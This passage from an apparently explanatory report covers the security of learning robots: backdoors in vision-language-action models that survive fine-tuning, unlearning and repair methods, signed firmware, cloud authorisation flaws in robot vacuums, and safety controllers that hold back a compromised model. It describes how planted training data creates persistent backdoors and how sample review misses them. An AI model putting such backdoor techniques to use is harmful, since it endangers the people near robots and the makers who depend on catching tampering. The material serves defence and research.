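*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, February 2026) showed that a backdoor can survive this process. The attack, INFUSE, assumes that the attacker controls a VLA before its release but has no access to users' data or later training. Fine-tuning changes some parts of a VLA 100 to 1,000 times less than others, so a backdoor that depends on the nearly unchanged parts can remain. The table gives average attack success rates after fine-tuning on clean data, calculated with the formula from *BadVLA*.

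| Model and setting | *BadVLA* | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, simulated | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, simulated | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| A version of OpenVLA on a real arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

The earlier *BadVLA* attack scored between 96% and 98% in its own simulated tests, where the attacker controlled the training. Clean fine-tuning therefore seems to have weakened the attack considerably, but not removed it.

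The real-arm figures are less impressive than they look, because the robot was bad at its tasks even without an attack. An unattacked model succeeded in only 29.3% of trials on average. When the arm had to put an object in a box, the INFUSE model succeeded 18% of the time without the trigger and 2% with it. The formula converts this 16-point drop into an attack success rate of 88.9%. The simulated results for OpenVLA and π0.5 are stronger evidence, since those models usually completed their tasks when the trigger was absent. SpatialVLA performed much worse, and even an unattacked copy succeeded in less than 30% of trials on three of its four tasks.

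Zhou and colleagues also tried resetting parts of the OpenVLA model that might contain the backdoor. After they reset 20% of the parts, the attack still scored 90.4% in simulation. The user of such a model would probably do better to start again from a different one.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model to remove the influence of particular training examples, using less computing than retraining would. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight methods under generous conditions. They supplied each method with the exact list of planted examples and allowed it up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. The models were a small image classifier and GPT-2, an early language model.

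No method matched retraining across the different kinds of poisoning. For example, when 2.5% of the classifier's data was poisoned to make it generally less accurate, its accuracy fell to about 70%. Further training on the remaining data raised this to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But the same method usually failed against poisoning that made the classifier get particular images wrong. Gradient ascent, which is meant to undo the poisoned examples' effect on the weights, left the classifier no better than guessing in the test of general accuracy.

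Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effects of planted examples are hard to undo. Planted examples moved the weights further than ordinary examples did, so reversing the change takes more training. They also moved the weights in a direction nearly at right angles to the direction clean examples move them, so further training on clean data does little to reverse the change. The team checked both ideas only on simple models, but the second is consistent with the survival of backdoors in robots.

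Newer methods have done better, usually because the defender knows the trigger. *TMT*, besides detecting backdoors, includes a repair that uses the compromised model as its own teacher. The program sets up two copies of a simulated scene, one with the trigger and one without. A frozen copy of the model, $\pi$, chooses movements for the normal scene, and the program carries them out in both. It then trains a second copy, $\pi_\psi$, to minimise

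$$\lVert \pi_\psi(o) - \pi(o) \rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_\psi(\tilde{o}) - \pi(o) \rVert^2$$

where $o$ is the normal scene and $\tilde{o}$ is the same scene with the trigger. The first term preserves the robot's normal behaviour, and the second teaches it to behave the same way when the trigger is present.

Before the repair, models with three different backdoors completed between 0% and 0.4% of their tasks when the trigger was present. Afterwards they completed between 92.2% and 95.5%, and their success rate without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The team tested the repair only in simulation and calls the evaluation preliminary. The repair does not require a clean model or a list of planted recordings, but someone has to reproduce the trigger first. Keeping two scenes identical while an arm moves through both would also be difficult on a real robot.

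Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, remove unwanted behaviour from robot models by adjusting selected parts of them. On one set of real robot data, their method got the same score for forgetting as gradient ascent, but the models' task success was 78% rather than 40%. The method needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, and Ranjan and Polyzou warn that it doesn't guarantee complete erasure. When they stored the weights with less precision, as developers often do to fit a model onto a robot's computer, the behaviour came back less than with other methods, but a maker should still test the compressed version that the robot will run.

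A maker that no longer has the training data can try subtracting the corruption. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, briefly train a corrupted model on a small substitute dataset chosen to make the corruption stronger. If this changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the repaired weights are

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta' - \theta)$$

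where $\alpha$ determines how much to subtract. They report that this nearly eliminated backdoors with little damage to normal performance. The maker still needs to know enough about the corruption to make it stronger.

According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods for removing corrupted data get rapidly worse when the defender has identified less than 80% of it.

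It might still be possible to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in language models and trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. This often weakened other backdoors too. In one model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Brief training on clean text alone did not have this effect. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a developer could plant its own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's.

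However, the backdoors that made a model produce a fixed sentence mostly survived when other kinds were removed. The backdoor in Bühler and Schutera's arm sent the arm to one fixed position, which seems closer to producing a fixed sentence than to changing language. Nobody appears to have tested whether removing one backdoor from a robot model weakens others.

### Whether a learning machine can be trusted again

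Nobody can read a compromised learning machine's weights to confirm that a repair worked, and tests can miss a rare trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A pessimist might conclude that such a machine can never be trusted again.

This is a good argument against relying on fine-tuning or unlearning alone, because both start from the corrupted weights and leave the maker to judge the result by testing it. But it doesn't apply in the same way to weights from before the corruption, or to a model retrained from a clean start on checked data. The maker can trust those because of their history, without having to prove that it has found and removed a backdoor. Technicians do much the same with recoded robots when they reinstall the firmware instead of trying to find every change an intruder made.

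The maker cannot reliably restore a compromised model without a record of its earlier weights and training. The maker may have deleted the old weights or be unable to date the corruption, or the fault may come from a base model that somebody else trained on unpublished data. Replacing the whole model is then the safest choice, even though the new one may be worse at the job and will need its own tests. The motors, joints and cameras can stay, so the robot may still be usable again.

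Even before the attack, the maker could not prove that the original weights were free of backdoors. It trusted them because it knew roughly where they came from and had seen them work, and it can come to trust a replacement for the same reasons.

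## Protecting the software, the network and the training pipeline

The maker of the kitchen arm can trust a replacement model only if it has records of where the model came from, and it has to start keeping those records before an attack. Most other protections also have to be in place before an attack, and some have to be built in at the factory because the maker can't add them after the arm is sold.

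### In the factory

On the production line, the arm's security chip generates a private key that never leaves the chip. The maker then signs a certificate, a short file that links the matching public key to the arm's serial number. The arm can later prove its identity to the maker's server by signing a random number, much as it does for attestation.

When robots share a key, someone can extract it from one robot and use it on the whole fleet, as happened with Unitree's Bluetooth connection. Hookii's mowers had the same weakness. Giving each robot its own key prevents this, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call separate credentials for each device essential.

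With secure start-up, a small program in the chip checks the maker's signature on the next stage of software before running it, and that stage checks the one after. If a signature is wrong, the robot arm doesn't start, so an intruder who gets root access and rewrites the operating system loses control at the next restart. A maker may also want measured start-up, which records what ran but doesn't block it.

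The arm should also check its weights. At an assumed 500 megabytes per second, hashing 15 gigabytes takes 30 seconds, a delay that would annoy an owner who starts the arm every morning. The maker can shorten it by dividing the file into blocks, hashing each block, and then hashing the hashes in groups until one is left, which the maker signs. Several processor cores can then check blocks at the same time while the arm loads them.

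All of these protections depend on a secure chip. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source security chip design. The flaw now has a patch.

The maker also has to close the debugging ports, which are connectors or network services that give engineers full access during development. Using the open maintenance service on Hookii's mower was the testers' first step towards reaching the whole fleet. Repair technicians may still need a way in, so the maker could design the port to open only with a signed permission that names one serial number and expires within a day.

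### Updates that only move forwards

The arm should install only updates that carry the maker's signature. The Hypershell exoskeleton instead checked updates with a 16-bit checksum, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. A checksum catches accidental transmission errors, but calculating one requires no secret, so anyone who alters the file can also produce a matching checksum.

A signature alone doesn't stop an attacker from installing an old version. If version 12 has a flaw that version 13 fixes, version 12 still has a valid signature. The maker can prevent this by giving each release a number $v$ and having the arm store the lowest number it will accept, $c$, in a memory that can only count upwards. The arm then installs a release only if

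$$\text{the signature is valid} \quad \text{and} \quad v \ge c$$

Once version 13 has started properly, the arm raises $c$ to 13. If it raised $c$ earlier, a faulty update could leave it with no version it could run.

Some older Xiaomi robot vacuums lacked these checks. Valetudo's *Cloud replacement for vacuum robots enabling local-only operation*, a guide for owners who want to stop using the maker's cloud, explains that newer firmware had closed one route for installing updates, but a factory reset restored older firmware in which it was open. The vacuum then accepted altered firmware because updates weren't signed. These owners were changing their own machines, and many would object if the maker stopped them. But a previous owner could have used the same route to install malicious firmware before passing the vacuum on.

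Even with this protection, the maker of a learning robot can use the simplest repair, going back to earlier weights, by signing them again with a higher version number. Suppose the arm is running version 57 of its weights, the maker finds a backdoor in it, and version 41 is the last clean one. The arm will refuse version 41, but it will accept the same weights signed as version 58. An attacker can't do this without the private key.

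### Setting up the arm at home

When someone first connects a phone to the arm, the arm should check that they are allowed to control it. It could require a code printed on its base, or accept a new phone only for a minute after somebody presses a button on the arm. The HOBOT window cleaner had no such check and accepted commands from any device in Bluetooth range, which could be about 70 metres according to its radio's data sheet. It also accepted exact repeats of earlier commands, so an attacker could record a command and send it again later. Giving each message a number that the robot accepts only once would prevent this.

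The owner can also put the arm on a separate Wi-Fi network from the household's laptops. A hacked laptop then can't reach the arm directly, even if the maker has left a port open. But this helps only as long as the attacker can't get onto the arm's network, and some makers have relied too heavily on attackers being kept out.

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes this problem in a rugged four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Anyone who joined the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could open its administration page and control system without logging in. They could then watch the cameras, steer the robot, change its sensors and send commands, including the emergency stop.

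The advisory, from 27 July 2026, covers two more flaws in the same version of the robot's app. One let a modified app join a live session unnoticed alongside the real operator. The other was that messages between operator and robot lacked cryptographic protection, so an attacker on the local network could intercept and alter them, disconnect the operator and keep the operator from regaining control.

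A login would have stopped a stranger from opening the administration page, but an attacker able to alter messages could still do so after the operator logged in. To prevent this, the robot has to check that each message comes from the operator's device and that nobody has changed it on the way.

At the time, INCIBE listed no known attacks and no fix. GCVE's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025) records an earlier Vision 60 flaw, from October 2025, that attackers could also exploit without logging in.

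### What the cloud service lets each robot do

Shark avoided the mistake of a shared key by giving each robot vacuum its own certificate, but its cloud service never limited each certificate to its own robot. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* explains that the cloud kept a record of each vacuum's state, and software on the vacuum ran, with root access, any commands it found in one part of that record. The researcher tokay0 could use one vacuum's certificate to put commands in the records of others.

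*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth, a tester at the security company Finite State, who calls this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Shark's service identified which vacuum was connecting (authentication) but let it do far more than it should have (authorisation).

The remedy is least privilege, which means giving each user, program or device only the permissions its job requires. The kitchen arm only needs to report its own state and read commands addressed to it, so it should not be able to send commands to other arms or detect that they exist.

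The size of the fleet makes this more important. Suppose somebody extracts the certificate from each robot with probability $q$ in a given year. In a fleet of $N$ robots, the chance that at least one certificate gets out is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

With $q$ at one in 100,000 and $N$ at 673,816, the number of vacuums that responded to tokay0's probe, the chance of at least one leak is about 99.9%. The attackers control about seven robots by the end of the year if each certificate controls only its own robot, but the first leak exposes all of them if a certificate also works on the others.

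In the example, every vacuum that responded counts as vulnerable, although tokay0 said the exact number is hard to estimate, as quoted in Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords*. The vacuums that responded were 44% of the 1,517,605 whose serial numbers tokay0 saw. All of these were in one region of Amazon's cloud, and a certificate worked only within its own region. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

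Shark could also have limited the damage on the vacuum itself by having its software accept only a short list of commands, such as "start cleaning" or "return to the dock". An intruder in the cloud could then do much less than with software that runs any command with root access.

SharkNinja fixed the flaw 141 days after tokay0 reported it on 1 March 2026, missing the date it had promised. The fix came a week after the public disclosure, which CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* dates to 13 July. According to Tom's Hardware, a similar flaw in February exposed roughly 6,700 of DJI's Romo vacuums, and DJI fixed it within weeks.

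### Messages between the robot's own programs

Without further protection, any program that can reach the kitchen arm's internal network can publish movement commands on the ROS 2 channel that the motor control program reads.

*SROS2* (2022) presents a set of tools, also called SROS2, for closing this gap. The tools switch on security features in DDS, the messaging standard that ROS 2 normally uses. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) describes three of these features: authentication, access control and encryption.

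To use them, the arm's maker creates a master key, which it keeps off the robot. It uses this key to sign a certificate and a list of permissions for each program. The camera program may publish images, the VLA program may read images and publish movements, and the motor control program may read movements.

When the arm starts, programs that need to communicate exchange certificates in pairs and check them against the master key's public half. Each program then proves that it holds the private key for its certificate. The two programs check each other's permissions and agree on a shared secret, which they use to calculate keys for encrypting their messages. The encryption method, AES-GCM, also lets the receiver detect altered messages. An intruder who takes over the camera program can still send false images, but can't send movement commands to the motors.

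DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019) pointed out in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* that SROS2, the security layer for ROS 2, assumes the operating system is sound and doesn't keep checking that its own files are intact. They attacked it by spying on the encryption software while it ran and by altering the settings file that lists where the keys are. SROS2 therefore offers little protection once an intruder has root access. The testers of Hookii's mower, which ran ROS 2, already had root access, so encrypting the messages between its programs would hardly have slowed them down.

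Deng and colleagues found flaws in the design of SROS2 itself in 2022. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), one flaw let a program keep its access after the maker had revoked its certificate. If the maker learned that an intruder controlled the arm's camera program and revoked its permissions, the intruder might still go on reading and publishing messages. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also cite research in which attackers stole stored SROS2 keys through the software supply chain and used them to interfere with the control of an autonomous vehicle.

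Encrypting messages and guaranteeing their delivery also take time. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* gives a rate of 100 to 1,000 control messages a second for four-legged robots, which leaves 1 to 10 milliseconds for each. A maker may be tempted to save time by leaving motor commands unprotected, although those are the messages an attacker would most like to forge.

*Securing Swarms* (2025) argues that these weaknesses are a reason to monitor the network as well. SROS2 is still worth using, because imperfect access control on the motor channel is much better than none. But it can't protect against a fault in a program that is allowed to use the channel. If the VLA has a backdoor, the VLA program will send harmful movement commands with a valid certificate, and the motor control program will accept them.

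### Recordings, weights and releases

The maker's programmers write the arm's code, but its weights depend partly on recordings from kitchens the maker has never seen. Protecting the weights starts with provenance, a record of where data, code or a model came from and who changed it. For each recording, the maker should store the file's hash and note which person or arm made it, when, which version of the weights was running, and who labelled or edited it. Each arm can also sign its recordings with its own key, so that nobody else can submit recordings in its name.

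Provenance doesn't show that a recording was made in good faith, since the contributor with the blue sponge could have signed all 103 recordings. But it would let the maker find and remove them later.

The maker should also have somebody review contributed demonstrations before training. Checking a sample is not enough when the attacker needs only a few. If a reviewer watches a random fraction $f$ of the recordings and $k$ of them are planted, the chance of seeing at least one planted recording is about

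$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If three recordings are planted, a reviewer who watches a tenth of the collection has a 27% chance of seeing at least one of them, and a reviewer who watches half has an 88% chance. For a small collection, watching everything is easier. At 30 seconds each, 323 recordings take less than three hours to watch. The 22,900 recordings in LeRobot's community collection would take about 191 hours, or nearly five working weeks, which a company could manage but a hobbyist probably could not.

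A program can help by picking out the recordings that differ most from others with similar instructions. In Bühler and Schutera's planted recordings, the commands held the arm in one position while the instruction was to move a brick, so these recordings should be easy to find. Recordings that carry a hidden trait, as in subliminal learning, might not stand out.

Another precaution is to limit how much data any one contributor can supply. In the delivery robot example, a limit of 1% would let an attacker who submits distances of 0.2 m shift the passing distance by only 8 mm. The limit works against drift, provided the attacker can't open many accounts, but it is a poor defence against backdoors, because three recordings out of 323 are only 0.93% of the collection and so fall within it.

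A maker that downloads a model or dataset should check the publisher's signature, record the exact version by its hash, and keep its own copy. A file format that stores only numbers avoids the danger of pickle files. The July 2026 breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which the independent evaluator METR investigated in August, is a good reason not to trust a single host.

Employees who collect or label recordings should not also approve releases. The update server can enforce this by requiring signatures from two people in different teams, so that one dishonest employee or hacked account can't send new weights to the fleet alone. In the XZ case, the contributor who planted the backdoor apparently had access to the signing key too. Separating these roles doesn't help if an honest approver signs weights that contain an unnoticed backdoor, so the approver also needs evidence about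 how the new weights behave.

That evidence comes from a fixed behavioural test that every version must pass before release. The release team should keep the test scenes secret so that nobody can choose training data to suit them, and should compare each version's results with those of the version it originally approved.

It also has to decide how many failures to allow. Suppose the approved version fails 2 of 120 trials, as the policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* did, and a new version is worse, failing 5% of the time.

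| Rule for release | Chance that an unchanged version passes | Chance that the worse version passes |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2 failures in 120 | 68% | 6% |
| At most 5 failures in 120 | 98% | 44% |

The strict rule holds back nearly a third of the good versions, and the lenient one lets through almost half of the bad ones. More trials would improve both figures, but a maker under pressure to ship may prefer the lenient rule. Neither rule would reveal a backdoor if its trigger never came up during the trials.

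### Signatures that have to last ten years

A kitchen arm sold in 2026 could still be working in 2036. If the maker's public key is stored permanently in its chip, the arm will keep accepting firmware signed with the same method throughout those years. An attacker who learned to forge those signatures in 2033 could install their own firmware on an arm that had been secure when it left the factory.

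On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and urged owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods immediately. NSA (2026) notes that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys and code that secure start-up depends on, may be difficult to update during a device's life. Buyers who delay the change may have to replace the hardware.

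The warning doesn't identify the weakened methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes from the algorithms listed in the warning that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Many devices use these curves for signatures, and SROS2's tools use one of them, P-256, for robots' certificates. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred a larger curve and the older RSA method with keys of at least 3,072 bits. The new list might therefore be the same even if there were no new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, also report that the guidance doesn't say these algorithms have been broken.

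Hurst's cautious reading of the document seems right, but the disagreement matters little to a maker designing a new robot arm, because moving to a post-quantum signature now costs much less than replacing the chip later. The main choice is ML-DSA, which Valsorda considers sound. Signatures in its largest version take up 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve method. The extra size is negligible for a 15-gigabyte model but could be a problem for the small processor in a single motor.

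The NSA has also encouraged signing firmware with signatures built only from hash functions. Each private key can make only a limited number of signatures, because each one uses a part of the key that must never be reused. A key good for 1,024 signatures would last nearly 20 years at one firmware release a week. If a maker signed new weights every five minutes for a fleet that learns continuously, the same key would run out in less than four days, so ML-DSA would suit the weights better.

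Arms already in use are harder to protect. If updatable software checks the signatures, the maker can send an update, signed with the old key, that replaces the old key with a post-quantum one. It has to do this before attackers can forge the old signatures, because they could then install a different key the same way. If the old key is permanently stored in the chip, the maker may have to replace the arm's computer. Matishak and Martin report that 3,072-bit RSA may serve as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change.

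The maker has some time to replace its signing key, because a forged signature is useful only while robots still accept the old one. Protecting encrypted video is more urgent, because an eavesdropper can store it today and decrypt it years later.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. This could affect robots for the armed forces, but the NSA's advice doesn't bind the maker of a kitchen robot arm. For other federal systems, Otto gives a deadline of 2030, while Matishak and Martin describe a general deadline of 2035, with earlier ones for the most important systems, including 2031 for digital signatures. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out which older methods products should stop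 using and what should replace them.

### Retiring the arm

When the owner sells or discards the arm, a factory reset should erase the Wi-Fi password, the stored video and any settings the arm learned from the household. Shark's vacuums stored Wi-Fi passwords in readable form, and Hookii's mower held more than 8.4 gigabytes of logs as well as 3D maps of the property. Reading this data is only a leak, but a Wi-Fi password could help someone compromise the next arm the household buys.

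The maker's server should also revoke the old arm's certificate, or issue a new one to the next owner. Otherwise somebody could buy a scrapped arm, extract its key and connect to the cloud service posing as a customer. The maker should keep the provenance records after the arm is gone, because the arm's recordings may still be in the training data.

### What current guidance asks for

The main technical guidance treats the device and the learned model separately. For connected devices, NIST's *IoT Device Cybersecurity Capability Core Baseline* (2020) includes a unique identity, controlled access and secure updates. The European standard for consumer devices, ETSI EN 303 645, prohibits universal default passwords and requires makers to disable accessible debugging ports. If Hookii had followed that standard, the testers could hardly have extended their access from one mower to 267.

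Neither document is about trained models. NIST published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) for those, and ETSI published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and several partners issued *AI Data Security* (2025), which lists poisoned data and data drift as separate risks.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could make a robot unsafe. It doesn't cover consumer robots such as the kitchen arm.

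| Guidance | What it asks for learned components |
|---|---|
| NIST (2024) | Check training data for poisoning and tampering before use, and track its provenance |
| CISA and partners (2025) | Track where data came from, verify it with hashes and signatures, and monitor for drift |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Document data and models, publish hashes of released models, test before release and again after major updates, and dispose of models and data securely |
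| ISO 10218:2025 | Nothing specific to trained models |

ETSI's list comes closest to covering the arm's whole life cycle. Its testing requirements would be hard to apply to the fleet in *Learning While Deploying*, which received new weights every 50 training steps, because someone would have to decide which updates were major. NIST and CISA say more about the data, but a maker could follow both sets of guidance and still train on three planted recordings that every reviewer had missed.

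None of these documents specifies how many trials a robot with learned behavior must pass. ISO 10218 instead requires certain safety functions, such as the emergency stop, to work reliably no matter which program is moving the arm.

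## Limiting the harm a compromised robot can do

If someone has root access to the kitchen arm, or its VLA has a backdoor that the maker missed in testing, the arm will carry out harmful commands as readily as useful ones. The safety of anyone near it then depends on limits that those commands can't override.

### A safety controller out of the attacker's reach

A safety controller can provide such limits because it does so little. It is typically a small processor with its own sensors and its own switch for the motors' power. It cuts the power if the arm's speed, force or joint positions go outside fixed limits, and it needs no information about the arm's task to do this.

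A hardwired emergency stop is simpler still. Current flows through the button to a relay that keeps the motors powered. Pressing the button or cutting the wire breaks the circuit, so the relay opens and springs clamp the brakes onto the joints. No software is involved, so an intruder who controls the main computer can't disable the button. A switch on a cage door can work the same way, and would protect an operator misled into entering by a false screen like the one in the ABB study.

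Keeping the safety controller separate from the networked computer matters as much as the limits it enforces. If the controller read its speed limit from a file on that computer, an intruder could simply raise the limit. *S3A* (2012) describes a design for protecting machinery against malware such as Stuxnet, which reprogrammed industrial controllers. The design prevents such tampering by assuming that trusted engineers install every update in person. But a maker with 10,000 robot arms in people's kitchens then can't quickly fix a mistake in their safety controllers. That is tolerable only if the controller's program is short enough for engineers to check very thoroughly before the arms are sold.

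### How far a robot travels before it stops

A robot on wheels is moving at 1 m/s when its safety controller detects a person ahead. The controller takes 0.1 s to react, and the brakes slow the robot by 2 m/s every second. With speed $v$, reaction time $t$ and braking rate $a$, the robot travels

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 1 \times 0.1 + \frac{1^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 \text{ m}$$

If the safety controller always brakes while the person is more than 0.35 m away, the robot stops before it reaches them. The formula for this distance has no term for the learned model, so the distance is the same whether the model has a perfect safety record or a backdoor that makes it drive at people.

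This works only if the safety controller also enforces the 1 m/s limit. Otherwise the model could command the robot to speed up during the 0.1 s before braking starts. At an acceleration of 5 m/s², the robot would reach 1.5 m/s and need about 0.69 m to stop.

The calculation also assumes that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers another 0.96 m in the 0.6 s the robot takes to stop, so the controller would have to start braking when they were 1.31 m away.

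The sensor and the brakes must also be trustworthy. If the brakes worked at half strength, the robot would need 0.6 m to stop for a stationary person. If the sensor missed the person, the brakes would never engage. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes this failure in an imagined forklift whose emergency brake relies on AI to recognise a possible collision. This brake is separate from the program that drives the forklift, but it has the weaknesses of a learned system.

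### The Simplex design

The Simplex design gives a robot a complex controller that does the job well but that nobody can fully verify, and a simple controller that engineers have verified. A decision module normally uses the complex controller's commands and switches to the simple controller when the robot is close to an unsafe state. This avoids cutting the power whenever something looks wrong, which would make many robots useless.

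Lui Sha, the computer scientist who developed the idea, explains it with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. In his example, engineers have a slow sorting method they can prove correct and a fast one they can't. They let the fast program rearrange a list but not add, delete or change anything in it, and then quickly check that the list is in order. If the list is out of order or the program takes too long, they use the slow method instead. The result is always correct, even if the fast program is faulty or malicious.

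Checking a robot's commands is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. But the decision module only has to check whether the robot could still recover afterwards. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one such test. The module can allow the command if the robot would stay safe with the complex controller running for one more control interval and the simple controller running from then on.

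The stopping distance is an example of this test. The robot travels 0.1 m during the 0.1 s control interval, while the complex controller is still in charge, and another 0.25 m while the simple controller brakes.

Sha gives three conditions for the design to work. Faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must do its job despite every fault the engineers have planned for. The first is the hardest to meet when an intruder causes the fault. If both controllers run on one operating system, someone with root access can change either. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that even an accidental fault in a shared operating system can crash the simple controller. Some later versions of Simplex therefore put the simple controller and the decision module on a separate chip.

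*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a rover that a small neural network drove along a corridor. A hypervisor, a program that runs isolated virtual machines on the same hardware, divided the rover's one computer in two. The network's half had the camera and an internet connection. The safe half had no internet connection and was the only half that could send commands to the motors. It read a laser distance sensor instead of the camera, so a misleading sign in front of the camera couldn't deceive it.

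As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe half limited its speed to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s, then stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe half triggered the stop within one 100 ms sensor cycle.

The team also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands, which normally went no higher than 1 m/s. The rover weaved and the safe half repeatedly slowed it down, but it still reached the end of the corridor. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the attack was mild, and it didn't target the hypervisor or the safe half. They had also shrunk the safety zones at the rover's sides, both to avoid constant stops in a corridor 2 m wide and partly because the network never commanded more than 1 m/s. An attacker could command higher speeds, so the side zones should have been designed for the rover's top speed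 of about 3 m/s.

### Correcting a movement instead of stopping it

A robot arm that works among cups and bottles would stop all the time under a simple distance rule. A safety filter changes each command as little as possible to keep the arm clear of obstacles. Many filters use a function $h$ that is positive in free space and zero at an obstacle's surface, and allow only movements for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

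If $h$ is the distance to the obstacle and $\alpha$ is 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 0.5 m away, but at only up to 0.2 m/s when it is 0.1 m away. Because the arm must slow down as it gets closer, it never reaches the obstacle.

In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) added such a filter to an unmodified VLA. In 1,600 simulated runs among obstacles, the share without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%. The arm also completed slightly more of its tasks, 55.5% instead of 49.1%, although the filter made it worse at one of the four sets of tasks. In principle, the filter should have prevented every collision. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the rest to obstacles the sensors missed, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a quirk of the simulator.

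*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) tests a second filter, for moving hazards. The filter reduced collisions from 65.62% to 27.27% of simulated runs. On a real arm, it reduced the number of runs in which the arm touched the hazard from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16. When the filter finds no movement that meets its conditions, it carries out the model's original command. This is the wrong choice against an attacker, because a backdoored model could steer the arm into those situations, though it may be acceptable in an experiment on robots that make only accidental errors.

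The inequality applies to any command, whether or not somebody planted the behaviour behind it, so these filters could in principle restrain a backdoored VLA. To do so, they have to be independent of the VLA. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) instead guides its filter with the VLA's own attention, the internal measure of which parts of an image matter. If a backdoor altered that attention, the filter might protect the wrong object. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that accepts rules in plain language, but this filter is itself a learned model that somebody could poison.

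Even a filter that works correctly can make the VLA less reliable, because pushing the arm off its planned path may put it in a situation that was rare in the model's training. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that braking along the planned path reduces this problem, but then the arm can't go round the obstacle.

### Harm within the limits

A safety controller can prevent only the kinds of harm it measures. In the MuTRAP demonstration, for example, the robot could have cut the toy hand while staying within ordinary limits on speed, force and reach.

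How well a force limit protects people depends on what the arm is holding. Pressing with 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg, through a fingertip of 1 cm² gives a pressure of 0.5 newtons per square millimetre. The same force through 1 mm² of a knife's edge gives 50 newtons per square millimetre, a hundred times as much. A mug of bleach can injure someone even if the arm applies no force to them. The scope of the second part of ISO 10218 excludes loads that could themselves be dangerous, such as acids and molten metal (ISO, 2025), so a factory that handles them needs other rules.

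Medicine doses are easier to limit. Sha's example is a pump that gives a patient a potentially lethal painkiller at the press of a button. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, but the pump can be safe if a simple program caps the dose. The same cap would work against a hacked controller, but it would not prevent an overdose in a patient unusually sensitive to the drug or catch a controller that gave too little.

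The halved setting in the ABB study moved the arm less than 2 mm off its path. No sensible limit on reach would catch that, because the arm has to move much farther than 2 mm to do its work. To detect the error, a factory would have to measure the finished parts with equipment that the intruder couldn't also adjust.

An intruder can spy through the kitchen arm's camera without moving the arm, so the safety controller would detect nothing wrong. A sliding lens cover would help, as would a light wired to the camera's power supply so that software can't turn on the camera without the light.

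### Checking a plan before the robot acts

Preventing a robot from serving bleach requires checking what its actions mean. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses a language model for this check. The Binghamton team behind MuTRAP built the defence and presented it at the same IROS conference as the attack.

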